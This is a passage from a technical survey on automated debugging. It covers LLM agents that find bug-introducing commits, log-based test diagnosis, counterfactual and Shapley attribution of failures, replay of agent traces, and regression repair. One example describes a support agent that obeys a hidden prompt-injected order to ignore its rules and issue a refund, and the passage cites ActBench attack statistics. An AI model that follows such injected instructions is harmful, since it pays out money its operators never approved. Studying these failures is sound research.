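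Most other research starts from a known fix and looks for the commit that introduced the bug. The classic method is SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It finds the commits that last changed the lines the fix deleted. The method fails if the fix only adds lines, such as a missing safety check, or if the bug came from a different file.

*LLMBisect* (2025) first tried to improve on this in the obvious way, by having a language model read the commits that had changed the repaired function, from newest to oldest, and stop at the first one it thought had introduced the bug. The model was right in only 30% of cases because it stopped too early. Even a small error rate can cause this. A model that wrongly blames 5% of innocent commits, and has to get past 23 of them, reaches the real culprit only 31% of the time.

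The final system makes the model compare candidate commits before it decides. The system collects them in three ways: from the history of the repaired functions, from the lines the model considers most relevant to the bug, and from names in the fix's commit message. In each list, the model marks every commit that could be responsible and picks the most likely one. It then chooses among these three commits by a majority vote over seven runs. The system found the right commit for 182 of 200 security flaws in the Linux kernel, or 91%. The best older tool in the comparison found it for 51%.

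In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) also found that comparing candidates works better than judging them one at a time. In their SZZ-Agent, a model first chooses among the commits that SZZ finds. If the model rejects them all, the agent runs a binary search over the history of the repaired files. At each step, the model reads the old code and the code before and after the fix, then decides whether the bug is already there. Once about 32 candidates remain, the model chooses among them directly.

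On recent Linux fixes, SZZ-Agent had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of named commits that are correct with the share of correct commits that are named. When Risse and Böhme removed the binary search, the score was 0.82 and the cost per fix fell from $0.67 to $0.33. This is probably because one wrong judgement in a binary search discards the culprit for good, whereas a model that has all the candidates can revise its judgement.

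The simpler agent built from this result takes short strings from the fix and searches the candidate commits for them, so it doesn't have to read all the candidates, which can number more than a thousand. One fix replaced a call to `fsleep()`, which was unsafe in that place. The agent searched for "fsleep" and went straight to the commit that had introduced the call.

In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a model five tools for exploring a project's history, including ones that find who last changed a line or when a string first appeared. They left out git bisect because it requires compiling and running the code. With the small model GPT-5-mini, their agent scored between 0.56 and 0.82 on four sets of bugs and cost about one cent per bug. On any set, a general-purpose coding agent with the same model and an ordinary command line found at most 16% of the commits that introduced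 the bugs, so the choice of tools and instructions matters a great deal.

An agent shouldn't rely on the model's stated confidence. Lyu and colleagues inspected 50 wrong answers, and the model had reported high confidence in 40 of them. In most cases it had picked a plausible commit close to the real culprit or a later, related one. If the check can run, the agent can test the model's suggestion in two runs. The check should fail on the suggested commit and pass on the one just before it. If both runs fail or both pass, the agent still learns which way to continue the search.

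### Starting from a failure instead of a fix

These accuracy figures don't apply to an agent facing a new failure, because it doesn't have the fix yet. When Risse and Böhme withheld the fix's commit message and line-by-line changes, SZZ-Agent's score fell from 0.81 to 0.48, below the original SZZ method's 0.56. Even then, the fix determined which files' histories the agent searched. Risse and Böhme leave open whether an agent could find the culprit from a failing test or a crash report.

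*Fonte* (2022) does start from failures, and its first choice is right 36% of the time, according to *LLMBisect*. The two systems worked on different bugs, so the gap between 36% and 91% doesn't isolate what the fix contributes, but it is consistent with Risse and Böhme's experiment.

When an agent searches the history to guide a repair, a failing test that runs on old versions is more useful than a fix the agent has written itself. The agent can run the test before it has a fix, and the results are evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If the agent has to write the fix first, the search comes too late to guide the repair, and a wrong fix would probably lead it to the wrong commit.

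### Diagnosis from the logs alone

Ziftci, Greene and colleagues built Google's Auto-Diagnose, which diagnoses integration test failures without looking at the version history (*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google*, 2026). These tests start several servers and check that they work together. A failing test typically leaves 16 log files with about 2,800 lines. The test's own log often contains only a general error such as a timeout, while the real problem is in one of the servers' logs.

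Auto-Diagnose merges the logs by time and gives them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model, with some background information about the servers. The prompt contains neither the developer's code change nor the logs of an earlier, successful run. It includes an instruction to draw no conclusion if the failed server's logs are missing.

Three experienced developers reviewed the diagnoses of 71 real failures and judged 64 (90.14%) correct. In the other seven cases, Google's test infrastructure had failed to save some of the logs. The standard was fairly generous, since a diagnosis counted as correct if either its conclusion or any of the log lines it listed pointed to the cause. The reviewers also didn't own the code they were judging.

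Feedback from everyday use is less clear. Google reports that users marked only 5.8% of the diagnoses they responded to as "Not helpful", but 84% of the responses were clicks on "Please fix", which reviewers use to ask the author of a change to act on the diagnosis. Authors who rated the diagnosis itself clicked "Helpful" 51 times and "Not helpful" 30 times, so 63% of their ratings were positive. There were also only 517 responses across almost 225,000 runs.

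The 90% for Auto-Diagnose and the 91% for LLMBisect measure different things. Auto-Diagnose explains what went wrong during the run, for example that a server stopped because it received an invalid setting, but it doesn't identify the commit that introduced the setting. Google can often skip that step because the tests run on a change a developer has just proposed, and the developer can compare the diagnosis with the change. The tests are also isolated from outside services, which removes many causes of failure outside the code.

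A coding agent that takes over an unfamiliar project has neither advantage, but it can still begin with the logs. It may learn enough from them to repair the failure without any search. If not, it can at least find the exact error message, which a bisection script needs to recognize the original failure and skip versions that fail for other reasons.

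## Testing whether a change caused the failure

Once a search through a project's changes has identified a likely cause of the failure, an agent can test it by undoing that one change, leaving everything else as it is, and rerunning the check. If the check passes, the failure would not have happened without the change. This counterfactual test works well when a failure has a single cause, but it can mislead when there are two.

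### When two changes are involved

Suppose a program reads its tax rates from a file. Change A deletes the file, and change B misspells the file's name in the code that loads it. Either change alone makes the tax test fail. If the agent undoes only A, the code still looks for the wrong name. If it undoes only B, the code looks for the right name but the file is gone. The test fails both times, so the agent could wrongly conclude that neither change caused the failure.

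In the web shop from the delta debugging example, change 3 lets customers leave their postcode blank and change 6 looks up a delivery zone by postcode. The server crashes only when both changes are present. Undoing either one stops the crash, so each looks fully responsible. If the agent adds each change on its own to the old version, the server doesn't crash, so both look harmless.

Halpern and Pearl's theory of *actual causation*, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), handles the tax example by testing a change after altering some of the other circumstances. Let $N$ be the set of all changes, and let $F(S)$ be 1 if the check fails with only the changes in $S$ applied, and 0 if it passes. In simplified form, change $i$ is a cause if there is some set $W$ of other changes, possibly empty, for which

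$$F(N \setminus W) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad F(N \setminus (W \cup \{i\})) = 0$$

The agent undoes the changes in $W$ and confirms that the failure remains. It then undoes $i$ as well and checks whether the failure disappears. For change A, $W$ contains only B. With B undone, the missing file still makes the test fail, and with A undone too, the test passes. So A is a cause, and so is B by the same reasoning. In the web shop, $W$ can be empty. Every change in a 1-minimal set from delta debugging also meets this condition when $W$ contains every change outside the set. However, ddmin would return only one of the two tax changes.

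The theory identifies both changes as causes but doesn't divide the responsibility between them. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, does. The agent imagines adding the changes to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which change turns a pass into a fail. A change's share is its average contribution over all orders. With $n$ changes, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

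Two changes have only two possible orders. In the tax example, whichever change comes first breaks the test, so each gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the web shop, whichever change comes second causes the crash, so each gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The other six web shop changes get nothing.

| | Tax example | Web shop |
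|---|---|---|
| Undo one change | Still fails | Passes |
| Add one change to the baseline | Fails | Passes |
| Shapley shares | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Changes the agent must undo to stop the failure | Both | Either one |

The repairs differ even though the shares are identical, so an agent shouldn't choose a repair from the shares alone. With two suspects, it can run all four combinations. With many suspects, there are too many combinations to run, so tools that compute Shapley values sample some of the orders instead.

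### How the baseline affects the answer

The Shapley shares always add up to $F(N) - F(\varnothing)$, the difference in $F$ between the current version and the baseline. So they explain why the current version fails *when the baseline doesn't*, and choosing a different baseline can change them.

Suppose the web shop's developers merged change 3 last month and change 6 this morning. If the baseline is yesterday's version, only change 6 is new, so it gets all the responsibility for the failure. If the baseline is a version from before both changes, each gets half. If the baseline is a branch that has change 6 but not change 3, change 3 gets all of it.

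All three answers are correct, but they don't show which change is defective. If the shop serves countries without postcodes, blank postcodes are valid and change 6 should handle them. If every order needs a postcode, change 3 is wrong, even though it ran for a month without trouble. The newest difference may only have exposed an older bug, or it may be harmless in itself, like the improved wording that broke Zeller's debugger.

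A bad baseline can hide a cause completely. If the developers deleted the tax file last month and nobody ran the test, yesterday's version already fails. If that version is the baseline, this morning's misspelling gets a share of 0, even though the test can't pass until someone corrects the spelling.

### Resampling a step in an agent's run

An agent can apply the same test to its own failed run. Its *trace* records the messages it read, the actions it chose and the results it got back. The cause can be hard to find in the trace because a mistake's effects may appear much later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step but shows no sign of trouble until it is stuck in a loop.

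*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that two runs of the same task can diverge for reasons unrelated to the failure, so an agent can't compare a failed run with a successful one as it would compare two versions of a file. It also can't test a step by removing it, because the run needs some action at that point. The agent has to substitute another action, and the test then compares the original action with that substitute.

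*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model choose again. In one example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call paid out the money, but it only carried out the decision made in the previous step.

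To measure the effect of a step, Shah's system keeps all earlier steps as they were, has the model generate a new action at that step, and lets the run continue to the end. Because the model's outputs vary, the system repeats this several times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run. But the model also chooses a new action at every later step, which makes the effect of the original step harder to measure. Suppose the model follows the hidden order in 30% of new attempts and always issues a refund once it has decided to.

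| Step chosen again | Bad outcomes | Shift from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the purchase | 30% | 70 points |
| Decide to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 points |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 points |

Looking up the purchase did no harm, but resampling that step has as large an effect as resampling the decision, because the model then remakes the decision as well. Shah therefore selects the last step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, called the *point of commitment*. Resampling later steps no longer prevents the failure.

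The rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which may come long after the original mistake. If a coding agent misreads a request at step 3 and has a 20% chance of noticing at step 30, the rule would select step 30 given enough repetitions. With fewer, the effect at step 30 might not be measurable, and the rule would select an earlier step. If the model makes the same mistake every time, resampling has no effect at any step, so the method finds no cause.

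Shah's system also computes Shapley values for steps. Here $v(S)$ is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in $S$ stay as recorded and the model chooses the others again. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. The exact total for the shares was 0.91, which is $1 - 0.3^2$, so a resampled step goes wrong 30% of the time. The run fails with probability 0.09 if neither step is held fixed, 0.3 if one is, and 1 if both are. Each of the two steps should therefore get

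$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and close to zero for the irrelevant third step. Shah reports no test with two steps that are each enough to cause the failure, but the same formula applies. The run fails with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ when neither step is held fixed, and it always fails when either one is. Each share is then $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1 - 0.51) + (1 - 1)] = 0.245$.

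| The run fails if | Effect of resampling the first step | Effect of resampling the second step | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps go wrong | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.455 |
| Either step goes wrong | 0.49 | 0 | 0.245 |

In the second row, the point-of-commitment rule would select only the first step, although the mistake in the second step was enough to cause the failure on its own.

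Shah checked the method only on artificial runs with known answers. This is a sensible test of the arithmetic, but it gives no accuracy figure for real failures. The method also doesn't cover real tools with side effects, because finding out why a refund was issued could mean issuing it twenty times.

### Replacing a step with a correction

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original action with a corrected one, so it can also find mistakes that a model makes every time. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The system inserts each one and works out what would follow. The step's *Causal Responsibility Score* is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several work, the system keeps the smallest edit as the repair.

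CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate varied with the type of task.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 41.2% |
| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | 146 | 21.9% |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web searches | 335 | 44.5% |

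CausalFlow tested these repairs by executing the corrected code in the Python tasks, but for the web tasks a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. (According to the paper's main text, the mathematics outcomes were also predicted, but according to the appendix, they came from execution.) Bonagiri and colleagues manually checked 30 repairs from each web benchmark and found that about one in ten was wrong on SealQA Hard and one in seven on MedBrowseComp.

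The model that proposed corrections had the right answer as a reference, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp, but made almost no difference in mathematics and slightly improved the Python results. If the 21 points refer to the repair rate, hardly any SealQA repairs remain without it. The Python result is the most relevant here because an agent fixing a real program has no reference answer. On the Python tasks, simply asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, nearly twice as many as CausalFlow, though with larger edits.

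In mathematics, CausalFlow raised accuracy from 75.0% to 88.1%, the same as a plain agent scored without repair. CausalFlow requires its agent to write out typed steps, which had lowered the agent's accuracy before the repair.

Runs with several mistakes are a problem for any method that corrects one step at a time, because a single correction may not rescue the run, as in the tax example. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls the wrong tool and also misnames one of its arguments. Correcting the name makes the call work, but the run still fails because the tool is wrong, so the misnamed argument would get a score of 0. *MAGMA-GEN* therefore allows several corrections, one after another.

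### Recoveries that would have happened anyway

A corrected run can also succeed by luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated back office, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damage reports for an online shop. They took 62 runs that had failed consistently and restarted them from a random step with the agent's original action. Without any correction, 27.7% of the new runs succeeded.

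With a recovery rate that high, a method that needs only one success in three attempts would identify an arbitrary step as the cause $1 - 0.723^3 = 62\%$ of the time. The rate may be much lower on CausalFlow's tasks, but CausalFlow's score doesn't subtract such recoveries.

Canale and Soulis do subtract them. A language model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. They restore the environment to the moment before that step, insert the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score, which they call *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates. If $m$ of the five continuations succeed with the replacement and $p$ of the five succeed with the original action, then

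$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{m - p}{5}$$

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the weakest raised it by 32.3. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But every model did far better than the placebo, so the failed runs gave the models useful information.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models proposed a better email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash's diagnosis was only one step away, but its correction made things worse. It changed a refund amount at step 42, and all five continuations failed, while three of five succeeded with the original refund.

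### The argument for executed counterfactuals

Researchers often have a person or a language model read finished runs and label what went wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such labels can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers who blame an agent's history to restore the run to an intermediate state, change only the part of the history in question, and let the same agent continue, or else to use a method validated against such experiments.

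Researchers can change an agent's history by correcting an earlier error, inserting one, attributing the same words to a different source, or replacing the history with neutral text of the same length. For a coding agent, changing the history may not be enough, because a bad edit made at step 5 is also in the project's files. Correcting only the history tests the effect of what the agent reads, but the damaged file can still make the run fail. To measure the full effect of the edit, researchers have to restart from before step 5 or correct both the history and the file.

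Pakhomov and Nijkamp support their argument with two measurements. They first analysed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which some agents faced attacks hidden in their data. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% arrived in responses from services and the rest in local data such as files and stored memory. That figure mostly reflects how the benchmark was built, because its creators put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the classified tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data don't show that agents are more easily fooled by one source than the other.

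Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested replay itself. They saved 24 intermediate states in a test environment where tool calls fail at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always matched their saved states and one another exactly, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The snapshots didn't record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so every copy started the sequence from the beginning. Once they saved that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

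They therefore ask researchers to report how often a restored run agrees with the original when nothing has been changed. They say that none of the methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, reports this figure.

This evidence supports the argument only in part. The ActBench result shows that counting labels can mislead, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't compare a counterfactual run with a judgement based on the trace. The replay result is a warning for people who already run counterfactuals. That experiment didn't use a language model, and the final grade was the same in every state because the program retried failed calls until they worked.

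### Diagnosis from the trace alone

Reading a trace takes much less work than replaying it, and language models have become better at it. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, has 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Human annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each run. Bonagiri and colleagues cite an accuracy of 14.2% for the best models at the time in finding that error.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) improves on this by reorganizing the trace. The system works backwards from the final result, following messages between agents and numbers or names that reappear. It shows the model the steps it finds this way in detail, along with a short summary of the whole run.

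*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, which looks for the faulty step using a model's internal representations instead of asking a model for a verdict. SOAP runs a small open model over the trace, compares the model's representation of each step with patterns from other failed runs, and gives unusual steps a high score. These scores alone tend to pick out steps that come too late, because later steps inherit the mistake and look even more unusual. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention, which indicates how strongly one step draws on another, to pass part of a later step's score back to the earlier steps it depends on. On the shorter Who&When runs, this adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%.

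| Method | Model | Shorter runs (9 steps on average) | Longer runs (52 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole trace | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.7% | 3.5% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable. CoLFA's model had the correct answer to each task, while SOAP's did not, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the runs. SOAP learns what failed runs look like without labels, but its developers used labelled runs to choose its settings.

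Accuracy falls on longer runs. On LongRCA, a benchmark with an average of 156 steps per run, CoLFA found the exact step in 21.8% or 23.6% of cases, depending on the model, and came within five steps in about a third. Luo and colleagues haven't tested whether correcting the steps it finds would make the failed runs succeed.

Models can also stop searching too soon. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, repeatedly told models to challenge their diagnosis and look for evidence they hadn't read. On 50 failures with logs of about 286,000 tokens, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score for identifying the type of failure from 0.47 to 0.61. Just asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.48. For GPT-5.5, however, both instructions worked equally well, and on short traces the extra rounds often made a model abandon a correct answer.

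*VERSE* (2026) replayed coding agents' runs on about 300 tasks and reports that naming the type of failure is easier than finding the step that caused it. It concludes that finding the step requires execution.

The low accuracy figures may make trace reading look worse than it is, because a failed run can have more than one reasonable diagnosis. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that earlier pessimism about language models came largely from benchmarks that accept only one diagnosis. Creating failures deliberately is one way to get firmer labels. *Who&When Pro* does this for 12,326 runs by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error.

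ReplayRCA shows that choosing the same step as other models can differ from choosing a step where a correction works. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth on repair, although the repair ranking is too uncertain for this difference to mean much. Corrections at the most popular step raised the success rate by 48.1 points, and corrections elsewhere raised it by 30.5. The popular step was usually a better place to intervene, but many corrections at other steps also worked, and a benchmark with one right answer would have marked them wrong.

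### The cost of replay and the effect of chance

Replay is expensive if an agent tests every step. Suppose a run has $T$ steps and the agent continues it $K$ times from each of them. If the continuations are as long as the rest of the original run, the total cost is

$$\frac{K(T+1)}{2}$$

times that of the original run. With five continuations, a 21-step run costs as much as 55 complete runs, and a 66-step run, the average length in ReplayRCA, about as much as 168. CoLFA, by contrast, uses about 22,000 tokens for a LongRCA run, less than half of what a model needs to read the whole trace once.

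The two approaches work best together. A model can read the trace and suggest which step caused the failure, and replay can then test the suggestion. If the step is halfway through the run, five continuations with the correction and five with the original action take about as much compute as five complete runs.

This test must include the original action because language models rarely repeat a run exactly. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures by teams of agents, with the model set to vary its output as little as possible. When they restarted a task from the beginning, the same failure occurred 68.0% of the time. They raised this to 80.8% by building a replay system that returns the recorded results of all model and tool calls up to a chosen step and runs everything live from there, but the same failure occurred three times in a row in only 52.4% of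 cases.

When a failure disappears on a rerun, a different failure has often replaced it. About a third of the full reruns didn't reproduce the original failure, yet rerunning the task up to three times, with or without feedback on the failed answer, fixed at most 6.9% of the runs. One targeted correction at a suspicious step fixed 20.2%. An agent should therefore count a repair only if the task succeeds, preferably more than once. At ReplayRCA's recovery rate of 27.7%, three successes in a row would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

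Exact replay may be impossible with a model on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of the four repeats they could compare matched, whereas all 34 matched on a server they controlled. The sample is small, but an agent that uses a hosted model should expect to compare success rates over several runs.

Replaying a single decision takes less compute than replaying the rest of the run, and it avoids the randomness of the later steps. *Beyond Skill Evolution* uses this method to test whether an agent failed because it lacked the right information. The test restores the run to one point, changes the model's input and compares only the next decision. But a better decision at that point doesn't guarantee that the run would have succeeded.

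## Deciding whether to revert, repair or update the check

A counterfactual test can confirm that undoing a change removes a failure, but that doesn't mean an agent should undo it. Someone made the change for a reason, such as fixing an earlier bug, and undoing it would bring that bug back. The failure may even be the intended result of the change, in which case the code is right and the check is outdated.

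Suppose a program has one check for the old behaviour and another for the purpose of the change.

| State of the code | Check of the old behaviour | Check of the change's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Pass | Fail |
| After the change | Fail | Pass |
| After a full revert | Pass | Fail |
| After a good repair | Pass | Pass |

If the baseline is the version before the change, the regression-relative score is 0 after both the revert and the good repair, because the check for the change's purpose already failed on that baseline. The absolute score distinguishes them only if somebody has written that check; otherwise, the revert looks perfect on both scores.

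### Three classes of regression

In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) collected 200 regressions from open-source projects, 150 in Java and 50 in Python, to study how such bugs get fixed. They could classify all but four of the bugs using an existing three-class scheme.

In a *local* regression (139 bugs), the change breaks the function it edits. For example, jsoup keeps a list of open tags and closes one when it reaches the matching closing tag. XML distinguishes `<FOO>` from `<foo>`, so jsoup stores XML tag names with their capitals. A commit converted the names in closing tags to lower case, so the parser looked for `foo`, found only `FOO`, and left the element open. The old code had used the closing tag's name as written, which works for XML but fails when the user sets the parser to store names in lower case. Reverting the commit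 would have brought back that failure, so the developers instead made closing tags follow the same case setting as opening tags.

In a *remote* regression (50 bugs), the change breaks code that it doesn't touch. Overthere, a Java library for running commands on other machines, has one function that escapes special characters for the Windows command line and another that reports which characters callers still have to handle. A commit made the first function escape percent signs by doubling them. The second function still reported percent signs as unhandled, so callers escaped them again. The developers fixed this by removing the percent sign from the second function's checks. A revert would also have stopped the double escaping, but it would have removed the new handling of percent signs.

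In an *unmasking* regression (7 bugs), the change exposes an older bug. When the Java library univocity-parsers failed to read a file, its error handler threw an exception (an error signal), and a clean-up function then released the file. The clean-up function should always have passed the exception on to the calling code, but did so only if the clean-up itself failed. This bug had no visible effect because the thrown exception reached the caller anyway. Then a commit made the handler return the exception instead of throwing it, so the caller no longer received it after a successful clean-up. The developers corrected the clean-up function, whereas reverting the commit would have hidden the bug again.

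In the last two examples, the faulty lines weren't in the responsible change, so an agent that reads only the diff wouldn't find them. Developers fixed only 17 of the 200 bugs in the whole collection purely by restoring old statements, and all 17 were local. The true share of reverts is probably higher, because the Java collection started from fixes that came with a new test, and a developer who quickly reverts a bad commit may not write one.

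### Giving a model the responsible change

Ho and colleagues first measured how well existing repair methods work without any information about the change. They used only the Java bugs because several of the methods don't support Python. They judged patches by hand, counting a patch as correct if it was equivalent to the developers' own fix.

| Method | Bugs with a patch that passes all tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
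|---|---|---|
| Six traditional tools | 0 | 0 |
| CodeGen (2B / 6B) | 11 / 12 | 4 / 3 |
| InCoder (1B / 6B) | 13 / 14 | 5 / 5 |
| RepairLLaMA | 31 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (without / with test feedback) | 28 / 41 | 8 / 9 |
| GPT-4o (without / with test feedback) | 35 / 60 | 13 / 18 |

The traditional tools mutate the code or apply fixed repair templates. Ho and colleagues suggest that these tools failed because many fixes need code that exists only in an earlier version, and because the templates don't cover many of these bugs. CodeGen, InCoder and RepairLLaMA are language models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bug fixes.

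Next, they added the bug-inducing change to the prompts of the two GPT models. They assumed someone had already found this commit, for instance by bisection, and told the models which function to repair. Over all 200 bugs, GPT-4o with test feedback produced 39 correct repairs when the prompt included the change, up from 24 without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 14 to 20.

An ablation, in which they supplied only part of this information, shows how much the commit message and the code changes each contributed.

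| Information given to GPT-4o | Patches that pass all tests | Correct patches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89 | 24 | 27% |
| Commit message | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Code changes | 102 | 34 | 33% |
| Both | 107 | 39 | 36% |

The separate gains of 4 and 10 correct patches nearly add up to the combined gain of 15, so the message and the code seem to give the model different information, though a gain of four could easily be chance. Without seeing the change, the nine language-model setups in the earlier table together repaired 29 of the Java bugs. GPT-4o with the change also repaired 29. The extra information made one model much better, but it may not have made it possible to repair many bugs that no setup could repair before.

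One example shows how seeing the code change can help. Traccar, a GPS tracking program, gained a feature that read a compass direction from four bits. Four bits can hold sixteen values, but the feature was designed for eight directions, and the higher values produced bearings beyond 359°. GPT-4o couldn't find the valid range from the failing test alone. When it also saw the commit, it worked out that there were eight directions and limited the values accordingly.

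GPT-4o with the full information repaired 30 of the 139 local regressions (22%), 7 of the 50 remote ones (14%) and 2 of the 7 unmasking ones. The prompts may explain part of the gap between the local and remote repair rates. If the commit hadn't edited the faulty function, the prompt included the commit message but none of the commit's code. In the percent-sign example, GPT-4o would have had to guess from the message that another function had started to escape the sign.

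### Reverts that fix the bug and reverts that only pass

When the model was given the change, it often undid some or all of it, and sometimes this was right. In one project, Java code that generates JavaScript produced expressions of the form `"" + a + b` until a change grouped them as `"" + (a + b)`. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 2, the original gives the text "12" and the new version gives "3". GPT-4o restored the original form, as the developers had.

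In Apache Commons IO, a Java library for handling files, part of the change was worth keeping. A commit made `copyFile` copy a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) instead of the link's target, which broke programs that relied on the old behaviour. It also stopped the function from setting timestamps on links, which can cause errors on some systems. GPT-4o restored the old way of copying and kept the timestamp rule, as the developers had done.

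A third revert passed the tests but was wrong. Zip4j, a Java library for ZIP files, had trouble reading certain archives, so a commit made it skip any entry whose header gives a compressed size of zero. However, some valid archives put a zero there and record the real size after the data, so the library found only one of six entries in the failing test. GPT-4o diagnosed this correctly and deleted the new condition. Every test then passed, but the original reading errors could return because the commit had added the condition to prevent them, and no test checked for them. The developers instead kept the condition and exempted entries that record their size after the data.

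Ho and colleagues repeatedly found this kind of mistake in patches from models that had seen the change. Still, seeing the change helped overall, raising the share of test-passing patches that were correct from 27% to 36%. Even then, merging every patch that passed the tests would have meant accepting 68 wrong patches along with 39 correct ones.

Of 59 unsuccessful repairs that GPT-4o attempted with the full information, 44% failed because the model misdiagnosed the bug. In another 24%, the tests were too weak to expose the wrong patch. In 20%, the repair needed knowledge that the prompt didn't contain, and in 12% the model changed too much.

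### Newer agents and repository history

The GPT-4o version in this experiment dates from August 2024. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng et al., 2026) tested newer models on 83 regressions from 11 Python projects. The agents received the broken code and a description of the symptom, but not the diff that caused the regression or the tests used to evaluate the repair. In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Claude Code did best, repairing 57 regressions (68.7%).

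This rate isn't comparable with the 39 correct repairs out of 200, because it counts every patch that fixes the target tests and breaks no others. By a similar standard, GPT-4o with the bug-inducing change reached 107 out of 200 (53.5%), although it was also given the failing tests and the function to edit. Even allowing for the different bugs, the newer agents did better on a harder task. But Shi, Zeng and colleagues didn't test repair with and without the responsible change, so their results don't show whether providing it still helps.

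In a separate task, the agents did get the diff and had to name the lines that caused the regression. The best agent named exactly the right lines in only 17 of the 83 cases (20.5%). A partial revert requires knowing which lines to undo, while an agent can repair a bug without identifying every faulty line, for example by adding a guard somewhere else.

The part that needs reverting can be small, as it was in a bug in Checkmk, a monitoring program. When Checkmk has no information about a network link, it is meant to judge the link's state from traffic counters. A refactoring (a reorganization of code meant to preserve its behaviour) replaced `None`, which stood for missing information, with an empty list. Later code treated any list as real information, so it skipped the traffic counters and reported the link as down. The developers restored `None` and kept the rest of the refactoring.

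Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HAFixAgent*, measured the effect of repository history directly, though on bugs in general and not only on regressions. Their agent uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line. It starts with information from the commit for the faulty line, such as the diff or the function before and after the change. That commit often introduced the bug, but not always.

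The table shows the share of Java bugs for which the agent's patch passed all tests. In the columns headed "exact lines", the agent received the lines that the developers' fix had edited. In the other two, it received the ten lines that a tool ranked most suspicious based on test coverage. The history columns show the results for the best of three kinds of historical information.

| Model | Exact lines, no history | Exact lines, history | Estimated lines, no history | Estimated lines, history |
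|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.1% | 63.8% | 56.3% | 58.4% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 25.5% | 38.6% | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 15.1% | 24.8% | 10.5% | 17.5% |

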